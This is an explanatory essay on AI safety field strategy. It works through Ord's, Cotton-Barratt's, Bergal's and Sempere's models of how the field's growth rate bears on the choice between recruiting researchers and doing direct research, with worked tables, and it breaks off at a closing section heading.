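# How the assumed growth rate of AI safety research affects the choice between field-building and direct work

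## The choice between recruiting researchers and doing research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, for instance by pursuing aims that their developers never intended. In 2025 roughly 600 people worked on the technical side of the field, counting part-timers as fractions, and their number had been growing by about 21% a year. Anyone who wants to help can do research or spend the same time finding and training others to do it. Philosophers and funders have argued since at least 2014 over which is the better use of a person's time. Much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about how fast the field will grow and whether present effort affects that growth.

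A machine-learning engineer with some savings and a free year could do research, such as testing whether a language model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. Or she could run a course for graduate students in the hope that some of them take up such work. Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, gives the simplest argument for the course. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal (2026) writes that someone who uses a little time to bring an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of that friend's career has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution. This argument, which Bergal calls the naive case, depends on how good the research would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent.

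The value of recruiting a friend also depends on three other things. She has to be a counterfactual recruit, meaning someone who would not have joined without the recruiting effort. She has to join and finish training before the research is needed. And how much she adds depends on how many others are already doing the work. The field's growth affects all three, because if the field is growing quickly without recruitment, she was more likely to join anyway, and the field will be crowded by the time she can contribute.

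Many people are much better at one activity than the other, so the choice is easy for them. For people with a mixture of skills, like the engineer, it depends on the relative value of recruiting and direct work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote most of the early models on this subject while a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes this argument about social movements in general in *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015).

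### Terms

Field-building is work that increases the number or skill of people who will do safety research. *Building the field of AI safety* (2026), by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists many examples, including fellowships that pair beginners with mentors, career advice, student groups, conferences, shared offices, and grants to fund these. Older writing uses the term movement building, and Bergal's team uses capacity-building. Direct work is research on the safety problem itself, which some authors call object-level work. The two overlap, because an academic who spends most of her time on research can still train dozens of students, as 80,000 Hours notes, and a good paper can attract people its author never meets.

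Researchers often split their time, so counts of the field use full-time equivalents, or FTEs. UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE* gives the standard definition for research staff, which is the hours spent on research in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. A professor who spends a fifth of her working hours on safety counts as 0.2 FTE. One FTE working for a year produces one researcher-year, the unit used for everything below.

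The deadline for safety work is the date advanced AI arrives. If a method for checking an AI system's aims takes six years to develop and the system arrives in five, the method will be a year late. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) defined "soon" as within twenty years and "later" as the five decades after that. Forecasts now put arrival much sooner, so it is more useful to compare arrival in five years with arrival in fifteen.

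Growth is exogenous when it would happen whatever the present field does. For example, a chatbot might astonish the public and lead a hundred students who have never met a safety researcher to become one. Growth is endogenous when the present field causes it, as when a researcher trains two students, each of whom later trains two more. Economists who model a country usually take its population as given, but a social movement can recruit, as Sempere (2020) observes in *Research and Movement Building for Utility Maximizers*. Real growth is surely a mixture of the two. In the purely endogenous case, which Cotton-Barratt modelled, raising the total work done so far on a problem by 1% makes the total 1% higher at every later date. If growth is purely exogenous, the extra work is added once, without changing later growth.

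### How much work a growing field gets done

The growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in the number of full-time researchers. To see what it implies for a deadline, suppose that a field has N researchers today and grows at a continuous rate g. After t years it has N × e^(gt) researchers. Adding up their work from today to a deadline T years away gives a total, in researcher-years, of

N(e^(gT) − 1)/g

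The continuous rate is slightly lower than the yearly percentage because growth compounds within the year. For 21% yearly growth, it is the natural logarithm of 1.21, or about 0.19.

If the field starts with 600 researchers and grows at that rate, it will do about 5,000 researcher-years of work in five years and about 52,000 in fifteen. The fifteen-year total is about ten times as large because most of the work is done near the end, when the field is largest. The coming year's work, about 660 researcher-years, is 13% of the five-year total and 1.3% of the fifteen-year total.

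Other growth rates give quite different pictures. The table starts from 600 researchers in each case.

| Growth per year | Total in 5 years | This year's share | Total in 15 years | This year's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 20% | 9,000 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 3,800 | 16% | 20,000 | 3.1% |
| 21% | 5,000 | 13% | 52,000 | 1.3% |
| 40% | 7,800 | 9% | 276,000 | 0.3% |

The assumed growth rate makes a modest difference over five years, with the highest total less than three times the lowest. Over fifteen years, the highest total is thirty times the lowest. People who disagree only about the growth rate will therefore have fairly similar estimates of how much work gets done before an early deadline, but very different estimates for a late one.

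The bottom row is doubtful because growth of 40% a year for fifteen years would turn 600 researchers into about 93,000, and it is hard to say who would pay them. Fields stop growing at some point, and the size at which they stop is their plateau. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that movements can grow at double-digit percentages until the people who are easiest to reach or naturally interested have joined, and then growth levels off. If the field of 600 grows by 21% a year but stops at 2,000 researchers, it reaches that size in a little over six years. Its fifteen-year total is then about 25,000 researcher-years, less than half of what uninterrupted growth would give. The five-year total is the same in both cases because the field has not yet reached its plateau.

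### Why one more researcher-year is worth less in a larger total

The models in this debate mostly use logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000, although the second doubling takes ten times as much work. The value of one more unit of work is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the total. If every researcher-year did the same amount of good, this year's share of the total would not matter much.

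*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) considers problems for which nobody can estimate the effort required even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. It assumes that such a problem is solved completely once total work reaches some threshold, and that any less work achieves nothing. Since the threshold is unknown, the paper spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of having solved the problem after z units of work is then log(z/x)/log(y/x), and the chance that the next unit solves it is 1/(zw), where w is the natural logarithm of y/x.

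Suppose, using invented numbers, that making advanced AI safe will take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that the true figure is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. Each tenfold increase in work then adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 10. At a total of 5,000 researcher-years, one more raises the chance of success by about 1 in 35,000. At 52,000, one more raises it by about 1 in 360,000.

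Strictly, the total should also include work from past years, which the formula above leaves out. A field of 600 researchers that had always grown by 21% a year would already have done about 3,100 researcher-years of work. If that work is counted, an extra researcher-year is worth about seven times as much when the deadline is five years away as when it is fifteen years away, instead of ten times.

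A research field is usually a collection of problems, though, and safety research certainly looks like one. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that the same pattern should hold for such a collection, but for a different reason. He assumes that the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers at each level, and that the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If researchers take the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in difficulty demands about ten times the work for the same benefit, so the total benefit grows roughly logarithmically with the work done. The argument fails if a single discovery matters far more than all the rest, in which case he recommends going back to the model of one problem with unknown difficulty.

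Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety was close to its beginning when he and others began applying it there. He also tried a small simulation with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers worked on all the unsolved ones at once. Doubling the work from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of only 1.4, where logarithmic returns would have halved it. He suspected that this was an artefact of the set-up, since real fields tend to open new questions as they close old ones. If returns do fall that slowly, though, future crowding is a weaker reason to hurry. Much of the later argument depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic.

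### Two effects of the same growth rate

One way the growth rate affects the engineer's decision is by determining how crowded the problem will be later. If many newcomers will join regardless of what she does, so much research will be done by a distant deadline that one more researcher-year will add very little, but it will matter more if the deadline is near. This is a reason to give the near deadline more weight than its probability alone would justify. Fast growth in this respect favours doing research now, because this year's research counts in full towards a near deadline, whereas a student who needs three years of training may contribute very little by then.

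But the growth rate may also determine how many more people each recruit brings in. If people enter the field mainly because someone already in it taught or hired them, one extra person today leads to several extra people later. Faster growth then means more of these later entrants, which favours recruiting.

These effects push in opposite directions, so a growth rate such as 21% a year can't settle the engineer's choice unless we know what caused the growth. Two people who accept the same figure can give the engineer opposite advice if one thinks the newcomers are coming anyway and the other thinks people like the engineer bring them in. The cause of the growth also determines how many counterfactual recruits a year of field-building must yield to match a year of research.

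There are three positions on this choice. Ord favours building the field first, because research on a distant risk can easily turn out to address the wrong problem, while people and money can move to whatever proves important. He therefore thinks recruiting suits the early years and specialised research suits the later ones. Cotton-Barratt accepts much of that but argues for doing more research now, because if advanced AI comes early, only the people already in the field will have had a chance to work on it. The third position, which Cotton-Barratt also put forward in 2015, is that good research is the best way to recruit, because talented people are slow to join a field that cannot yet show them credible work.

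## The case for building the field first

Ord starts from what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling how likely a danger decades away is, what form it will take or what would help. His example is a woman who thinks AI is the greatest threat to humanity's survival and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that a different risk or a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that working on AI research policy would have been a better use of her time. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she left herself needlessly exposed to bad luck. If early and late work differed in no other way, an hour of work on a distant risk would be worth more the later it was done.

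That alone would be a reason for everyone to wait, but Ord thinks three kinds of effort are more valuable when done early: course setting, self-improvement and growth. Course setting means working out which direction a community should take and steering it there. For instance, a community might be training specialists in one risk when it needs people who can work on any of several, and it will waste less effort if it notices sooner. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that are easy to maintain. A person who takes a degree at twenty has more years to use it than one who takes it at fifty. Organisations can also improve themselves, and Ord thinks it is particularly important that they become less likely to collapse.

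Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Someone could earn money and invest it, and at a real return of a few percent a year it would buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. A fundraising campaign might do better for some years, until it ran out of easy opportunities. Recruiting can also compound, because some recruits will recruit others.

Difficulty foreseeing which problems will matter does little harm to investments in money, influence and supporters, since these can be redirected later. Suppose the engineer publishes a safety test for a type of AI system that nobody builds five years later. Most of her year's work is then wasted. If she had spent the year persuading three graduate students to join the field, they could have changed subject as the technology changed. This argument seems to deserve a good deal of weight, though it applies better to some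 field-building than to others. A programme that spends three years training students in one technique produces specialists, whose skills can go out of date much as a research result can.

Ord left room for some early research because of what he called serial depth. Builders can't start on a skyscraper's tenth storey until they have finished the ninth. Similarly, if safety requires a long chain of discoveries, each resting on the one before, researchers who arrive in the last year won't have time to work through it, however many there are. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others. He didn't know how many years' head start such a chain needs, but the examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most. That would be a much larger share of a five-year wait than of a thirty-year one.

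Early research can also help indirectly. It may show whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention, and it gives donors and academics something to take seriously. Ord accepts all this but thinks it supports his own view, because the research is then valuable for its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. This is fair, but it makes the practical advice less clear, since Ord would count an engineer who writes a good paper to attract students as building the field, while almost everyone else would call that work research.

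### Ord's numbers

Ord published the essay in July 2014. In a recent Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, the median was 2050. From this he estimated that most of the risk lay beyond the next 25 to 35 years.

With a wait that long, he thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. He thought it equally plausible that labour spent on growth, or on finding a better direction, could produce ten times as much value. He also wrote that an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later. He gave no calculation for any of these figures.

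A simple calculation for the field of 600 researchers shows what a ratio of a hundred to one requires. Suppose a year of recruiting brings in one researcher who would not otherwise have joined, and she starts work at once and stays. If the field's growth is exogenous, she adds one researcher-year each year until the deadline. If growth is wholly endogenous, at 21% a year, she also brings in others, who bring in more people in turn. In the last column of the table, growth is still endogenous but stops when the field reaches 2,000 researchers, however early that happens.

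| Years to deadline | Researcher-years added, exogenous growth | Endogenous growth | Endogenous growth with a plateau at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 15 | 86 | 12 |
| 25 | 25 | 611 | 12 |

So a hundred to one is easily achievable over Ord's 25 years, provided that the growth is endogenous and doesn't stop. Over five years, it would require a year of recruiting to bring in at least a dozen people. With logarithmic returns, the large totals would also be less valuable than they look, because most of the added work comes late, when the field is crowded.

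Over fifteen years, the early recruit adds less with a plateau (last column) than with no endogenous growth at all. Once the field is full, she occupies a place that somebody else would have taken, so recruiting her only filled the field slightly sooner. Ord anticipated this, suggesting that if a movement will spend a long time at its plateau, it may be better to think of growth as self-improvement. His example is an organisation that could raise $10,000 a year and learns to raise $1,000,000. It gains from having learned early, but the gain no longer compounds.

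He also warned against growing as fast as possible. A movement that grows quickly may attract many people who add little to its discussions, lose its core values or become more likely to collapse. Anyone planning to recruit has to weigh these risks against the benefit of growing sooner.

In 2014, Ord wanted more effort on course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", a period that ended in 2024. He expected the best career advice to shift after that to gathering flexible resources, and eventually to specialist technical work. Even on the dates he used, only 13 to 23 years of the original wait remained by 2026, and he has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down. His 2014 essay is therefore a much weaker argument for what people should do now than for what they should have done then.

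### The multiplier argument

Bergal's argument in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* requires only that recruiting someone takes little time compared with the work that person goes on to do. It therefore works over a much shorter period than an argument that relies on recruits bringing in further recruits over several decades.

As an invented example, suppose the engineer can spend a month either doing research or trying to recruit an equally able friend to the field. If the friend would then work for ten years, success would add 120 months of research, so the attempt breaks even with a 1 in 120 chance of success. If instead advanced AI arrives in five years and the friend needs a year of training, success would add 48 months, and the chance has to be 1 in 48, or about 2%. Both thresholds seem easy to meet, which helps explain why the argument appeals to so many people.

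The field's growth rate affects this calculation almost only through the chance that the friend would have joined anyway. If she would have joined two years later on her own, persuading her added only two years of her work, so the engineer should count 24 months instead of 120.

Most of Bergal's post is about one of the argument's two premises, that talented people are reasonably easy to persuade. She grants that careers might seem too chaotic to influence on purpose, but cites surveys and testimonials, collected by her team at Coefficient Giving, in which people credit particular programmes and groups with changing their plans. In her experience, a workshop or course can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good. Books and videos are riskier because a few reach a huge audience and most reach hardly anyone.

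She says less about the value of the research given up, although a brilliant researcher might achieve more in a month than her friend would in years. She says that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work and that several views are plausible. Still, she strongly believes that many of the people now being hired at the margin by larger safety organisations, such as Anthropic's safety teams and the evaluation group METR, could do more good elsewhere. They could found a field-building organisation or join one early. From 2021 she divided her time equally between grants for technical research and grants for field-building, then moved entirely to field-building because she judged that team's work to be several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. She adds that the opportunities in technical research look considerably better now.

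Bergal has an interest in the question, since her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and her post is partly meant to attract people to the kind of work it funds. But she also asked people outside the team for their opinions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, agreed that there is too little field-building, but put more emphasis on researchers doing some of it alongside their research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was more guarded about her claim that marginal hires should switch. He didn't know how many of them could do the work she describes, but thought those who could should seriously consider it.

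Shlegeris also compared Redwood with MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors. He thought it very unclear which had done more to increase technical safety research, and called MATS "at the very least competitive". His favourable view of MATS is useful evidence because he runs Redwood, but it is a much weaker claim than the several-fold advantage that Bergal saw in 2021.

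Like Ord, she thinks field-building can do harm by misrepresenting the field's main ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or giving power to someone who makes matters worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, as a substantial negative. She judges that the benefits have outweighed such harms, based on her general impression of what groups concerned with catastrophic risk have done over the years. Other evidence would be hard to find, but a reader with a different impression has little reason to agree.

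Readers of the post also raised the deadline. One guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. That reader would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Bergal thinks short deadlines count mainly against recruiting school pupils, since many older recruits do useful work within a year. Another reader expected a wave of donations from people who got rich through Anthropic. The field would then have plenty of money but too few people and projects to spend it on. If so, recruiting is worth more in the next few years than the recent past suggests.

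### A model of recruiting, research and earning

Neither Ord nor Bergal works out what share of a movement's people should be recruiting. Sempere tried to in 2020, during a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute. His mentor there was the economist Philip Trammell, who later co-wrote *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* with him (Sempere and Trammell, 2021). Their subject was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and through which many people came to AI safety.

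In the model, a movement has members and money. Each member does direct work, recruits, or earns money to donate. The movement can spend its money on direct work or recruiting, or invest it. Sempere looks for the plan with the greatest total value over an infinite future, discounting later value slightly each year.

The important equation describes how the movement's size changes. Sempere (2021), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, writes the yearly change in the number of members, L, as

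r2·L + β2·e^(γ2·t)·[k2^λ2·(l2·L)^(1−λ2)]^δ2

The first term describes how membership changes without any recruiting. Usually r2 is negative, because members die or lose interest. The rest is the flow of new recruits, which depends on k2, the money spent on recruiting, and l2·L, the number of members who recruit. The parameter λ2 sets how much the money matters relative to the people. The constant β2 sets how easy recruiting is at the start, and γ2 is the yearly rate at which it gets easier for outside reasons.

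That leaves δ2, which measures returns to scale. If δ2 were 1, doubling both the money and the recruiters would double the number of recruits. At 0.44, doubling them adds only 36%.

In the long run the best plan settles into steady growth, at a rate that a few lines of algebra will find. Call the rate g. A constant share of members recruits, so the number of recruiters grows at g. Spending on recruiting has to keep up with wages too, which rise at a rate γ1, so it grows at g + γ1. The flow of recruits therefore grows at γ2 + δ2·[λ2(g + γ1) + (1 − λ2)g]. For growth to be steady this must equal g, and solving for g gives

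(γ2 + δ2λ2γ1)/(1 − δ2)

Sempere's examples assume that recruiting becomes 1% easier each year, that wages rise by 3% a year, and that money and people are equally important in recruiting (λ2 = 0.5). In September 2020 Sempere first set δ2 at 0.5, which gives long-run growth of 3.5% a year. He soon lowered it to 0.44, which gives 2.96%. The table adds two higher values of δ2 and keeps everything else the same.

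| δ2 | Extra recruits from doubling money and recruiters | Long-run growth per year | Years to double in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 36% | 2.96% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3.5% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 11% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 23.5% | 3 |

The result depends almost entirely on δ2. The value of 0.44 is about the highest the model allows when investments earn 6% a year, and isn't based on recruiting data. Above it, the movement's total wages would grow faster than its investments, and the calculation would have no best plan. All the rows below the top one are outside the range the model allows, so they show how sensitive the formula is and are not forecasts.

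The same formula can produce the safety field's 21% annual growth in different ways. If the other values stay the same, δ2 has to be about 0.88, and the movement's own recruiting drives most of the growth. But δ2 can stay at 0.44 if recruiting gets 10% easier every year for reasons outside the movement, such as growing public interest in AI. The first case supports recruiting much more strongly than the second.

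Sempere found in 2020 that, for plausible values, the number of members doing direct work keeps growing, but their share of the movement shrinks towards zero. Nearly everyone ends up recruiting or earning money. He called this a "quasi-Ponzi" limit because most participants would never do the work for which the movement exists.

The limit is so far off that it is of little use to someone who expects advanced AI in fifteen years. In one of his examples, where the benefits of direct work diminish slightly faster than logarithmically, the share of members doing direct work eventually halves about every 84 years. In another, where they diminish slightly more slowly, halving takes about 3,500 years. He ran simulations for up to 10,000 years and suggested that a movement on such a path should compare itself to Christianity or Confucianism.

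In the simulations, a movement that starts with $10 billion has nearly all its members earn money in the near term rather than recruit, and it even shrinks a little at first. Investments grow by 6% a year and wages by 3%, so money earned early is worth more than money earned late. This fits Ord's wider point about flexible resources, which he says include money, but it doesn't support the narrower claim that recruiting should come first.

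Later versions changed the conclusions. By March 2021 Sempere had found that, in the long run, nearly all the labour that isn't earning money could end up in either recruiting or direct work, depending on the values assumed. According to a note in that draft, Trammell strongly suspects that without recruiting, movements lose members faster than they gain them, which would favour direct work. One result in the draft does support building first. A movement too poor to follow the best plan, and unable to borrow, should begin by spending nearly all its money on recruiting. Sempere hypothesises that this is because recruiting might return 10% a year at first, against 6% for investments, so the movement should recruit until the return on recruiting falls to about the return on investments.

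In the version of the model that Sempere and Trammell published in November 2021, the movement's size approaches a constant, with fixed shares of members in recruiting and direct work, while earning money to donate fades out. Growth stops because a fixed percentage of members leave each year and recruiting has steeply diminishing returns. Sempere told a reader that gentler diminishing returns would let the movement grow forever and make recruiting more attractive. He called the shape of those returns an empirical question, and nobody had measured it.

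These results apply to a "patient" movement, meaning one whose yearly discount rate is lower than the return on its money minus an allowance for rising productivity. With a 6% return and the other values from the 2020 example, the cut-off is 2.7% a year. The discount rate includes the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so the model's main results don't apply for anyone who puts that chance at 3% a year. The risk that nobody may be left to spend the money undermines the economist's usual reason for patience, which is that money grows if left alone.

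Sempere and Trammell also acknowledge that their model leaves out any movement that could appreciably reduce such a risk, for instance by working on near-term threats, which is what AI safety researchers hope to do. Since the model has no deadline, a recruit can never arrive too late, and research postponed for a century may still be worth doing. A model for AI safety would have to drop both assumptions, which would weaken the case for recruiting.

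*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* includes an uncertain arrival date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and concludes in its subtitle that the field should probably be spending more now. However, one reader noticed that the period of greatest effort in the results always began after the most likely arrival date. The reader could see why this might make sense while the movement was growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling, but wondered whether it counted against the model. Fast growth can evidently make waiting look attractive even when the model includes a deadline.

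### The 2026 poll

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, chose Ord's essay, then more than eleven years old. He normally features posts from the past few weeks, but people had been telling him that the site too rarely resurfaced its best older writing. He asked whether the movement had divided its resources correctly since 2014, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and the size and cohesion of the community. He added a poll on whether community growth should have had more investment over the past decade at the expense of research.

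Three readers explained their votes. One leaned mildly towards more growth but was not confident, because the movement had already been a marked success. This reader thought it still had too little talent and power for the problems it wanted to solve, and said that people and money had moved away from efforts that were producing growth several times in the decade. Clara Torres Latorre said that her answer rested mostly on her view of AI timelines. She thought people who expect advanced AI soon dominate the discussion more than their arguments deserve. On Ord's reasoning, a later arrival of advanced AI favours growth because recruits have longer to contribute.

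Ulf Graf thought effective altruists could work with the School for Moral Ambition, co-founded by the writer Rutger Bregman, and perhaps fund it in return for help with growth. He credited the school with getting Harvard students to consider a meaningful career over a highly paid one.

These opinions are about effective altruism as a whole and come from readers who chose to take part, so they can't show what more recruiting would have done for AI safety. To know that, we would need to estimate how many extra researchers it would have produced and what the research given up for it would have found, and nobody in the thread estimated either.

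The comments in favour of research date from July 2014, when the essay first appeared. One reader argued that concrete research teaches things abstract planning cannot, and that a talented AI researcher should do research whatever the movement as a whole needs. The same reader pointed out that a movement might disband, or its members lose interest, before the later period when they were supposed to do the research. This is a serious difficulty for any plan to build the field first, because the people recruited early have to be there at the end. In Sempere's simulations, 5% of members leave each year. At that rate, fewer than half of this year's recruits would still be in the field after fifteen years.

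## The case for doing research now

Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead and called that a long time. The next day, a reader questioned whether it was, and argued that if the amount of safety work is growing, someone who works sooner will do a larger share of the total. For example, if AI might become dangerous in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after the twentieth year, one person's research could be a noticeable part of the research available in 10 years but only a tiny part of what is available in 50.

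This argument depends on not knowing which date is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work by year 10 and 50,000 by year 50. With logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year is worth 50 times as much if the danger comes in year 10 as it is if the danger comes in year 50. If everyone knew that the danger would come in year 50, a person would achieve the same by doing her research now or in year 30, because either way she would add one researcher-year to the same 50,000. If she solved an easy problem early, she would only leave harder ones for later researchers.

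If the two dates are equally likely, research done in year 30 has a 50% chance of coming too late. Its expected value is 0.00001, compared with 0.00051 for research done now, which is 51 times as much. About 98% of the value of research done now comes from the chance that the danger arrives early.

Cotton-Barratt's main argument in his 2015 paper on the timing of safety work was that only people working today can do anything about dangers that arrive early, whereas many people will be able to work on those that arrive late. He also argued against putting off all research, since a catastrophe might come first or an unforeseen event might ruin preparations that take decades. He agreed with Ord that recruiting can produce more research than it displaces, but thought the shortage of workers before an early deadline might outweigh that advantage.

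### Early AI against late AI

The paper's two models compare one more unit of safety work aimed at AI that arrives within twenty years ("early AI" below) with one more unit aimed at AI that arrives in the fifty years after that ("late AI"). They don't compare research with recruiting. Cotton-Barratt left out the possibility that AI takes even longer, because present work probably matters less in that case.

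The two cases call for different work. People preparing for early AI may have to guess what kind of system it will be and make that kind safe, since they won't have time to find a solution that covers every kind. When a reader of his announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what such work would look like, Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to advanced AI, developing ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case machines could learn values easily. He thought all of these might prove useless but were worth trying in case they helped.

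If AI arrives late, researchers can look for more general solutions, and there is time to encourage others to take up careers in the field. Cotton-Barratt thought this encouragement could take decades to produce results.

The division is hard to apply. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that a funder can't follow advice on splitting money between the two cases if nobody can tell which case a piece of research belongs to. For instance, a method for finding out what a machine-learning system has learned might help in both.

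### When present work has no effect on later work

The first model, called the direct-value model here, assumes that growth is exogenous, meaning that work done now does not affect how much work other people do later. The value v of one more unit of work on a case is the probability p that the case comes about, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves the problem.

With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to n/r. Here r is all the work that people will have done on the problem by the deadline, including future work, with each unit weighted by how relevant it turns out to be. The factor n measures how relevant a unit of work done today will be compared with one done just before AI arrives. It represents the nearsightedness that worried Ord. Writing S for early AI ("soon") and L for late AI, the comparison is

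v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last ratio has late AI on top because a unit of work is worth less when it joins a larger total.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for numbers. The table gives their answers, including those for the ratio h(L)/h(S), which only his second model uses.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
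| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early AI against late AI | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work to each case | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the deadline, late against early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done up to 2015, late against early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. By this estimate, an extra unit of work on early AI is about three times as valuable as one on late AI, even though these researchers thought early AI was between four and five times less likely. Most of the advantage comes from the factor of 10 for crowding, which implies growth of less than 10% a year.

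In this model, faster growth strengthens the case for focusing on scenarios where AI arrives early. The table shows the size of this effect for the field of 600 researchers from the start of this report, with deadlines five and fifteen years away instead of Cotton-Barratt's longer periods. The last column assumes that today's research is equally relevant to both deadlines.

| Growth per year | Total work in 15 years, as a multiple of the 5-year total | Work on the early deadline is worth more if that deadline is at least |
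|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 1/3 as likely as the late one |
| 10% | 5 | 1/5 as likely |
| 21% | 10 | 1/10 as likely |
| 40% | 35 | 1/35 as likely |

Someone who expects 40% growth should therefore prepare for the five-year deadline even if it is quite unlikely. A plateau weakens the effect. With 21% growth and the earlier limit of 2,000 researchers, the fifteen-year total is only about five times the five-year total, as it is with steady 10% growth.

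### When present work raises all later work

Cotton-Barratt called it "particularly questionable" to assume that present work has no influence on future work. His second model, the growth model, goes to the opposite extreme by assuming that past work attracts more work, so the total work on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline.

Suppose people have done h units of work on a problem so far. After T years of growth at a continuous rate g, the total is h × e^(gT). The chance of success rises with the logarithm of that total, which is log(h) + gT. One more unit of work today raises log(h) by about 1/h and leaves gT alone. It therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is ten years away or sixty, and however fast the field grows. The comparison becomes

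v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Multiplying the medians now gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on early AI is about two-thirds as valuable as work on late AI.

If the field's own work causes all its growth, crowding no longer matters, because an extra researcher-year and the work that follows from it stay the same share of the field's total. In the field of 600, which would already have done about 3,100 researcher-years of work, one extra researcher-year leads to about 2.6 by a five-year deadline and about 17 by a fifteen-year one, and the total grows by the same factors.

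Switching from one growth assumption to the other turns a threefold advantage for early AI into a modest advantage for late AI, a fivefold change. The probability of early AI is the same in both calculations.

Only part of the change comes from the treatment of crowding. Replacing the crowding ratio of 10 with the past-work ratio of 3 accounts for a factor of 3.3, and the rest comes from dropping the relevance ratio of 1.5. Cotton-Barratt doesn't explain why the growth model omits this ratio. The omission makes sense if the main effect of present work is to attract people, since research can do that even if it later proves to have addressed the wrong problem. But if poorly aimed research also attracts fewer people, the growth model should include the ratio, and the result is then 0.99, almost a tie. The value of early work still falls a lot, but the reversal is less secure than it appears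 from the two headline figures.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that growth is mostly endogenous and never levels off. He thought these assumptions were probably unrealistic, and said that they favour work on late AI. He also assumed that work on one case does nothing to increase work on the other. He thought this was unrealistic too, but didn't know which case it favoured.

### From the models to the choice between research and recruiting

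These results are relevant to the engineer's choice because research is better suited to AI arriving early, and recruiting to AI arriving late. The connection is loose, though, because the models only give the value of a unit of work in each area. Cotton-Barratt says that anyone comparing particular opportunities must also estimate their leverage, or how much work each one produces for the effort spent.

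Suppose the engineer can spend a year either on research aimed at early AI or on recruiting people who will work on late AI. Her recruiting has to produce about 3.3 years of research on late AI to match her own year on early AI, according to the direct-value model's median figures. The true threshold is probably lower, because her recruits will work later, when it is clearer what research is needed.

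If a year of recruiting yielded ten years of research, in line with Ord's tenfold figure for growth, it would still be worth about three times as much as a year of direct work on early AI. The median figures therefore weaken Ord's conclusion but don't overturn it. Cotton-Barratt wrote only that the shortage of early workers could possibly overcome the extra leverage of recruiting.

He concluded more firmly that work on late AI is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, and that people should plan it with that in mind. In the field of 600, for example, if growth is wholly endogenous, one extra year of work adds seventeen researcher-years by a fifteen-year deadline, sixteen of which come from the growth it causes. With a five-year deadline, it adds 2.6, of which 1.6 come from growth. He was less sure whether attracting people for the late case was worth more than direct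 research for the early one.

The paper therefore recommends separate efforts for the two cases, with somewhat more for early AI than it was getting in 2015. Neither case is several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other in either model, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. This seems a more useful guide for an individual than the ratio of 3.3.

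### How much the estimates can support

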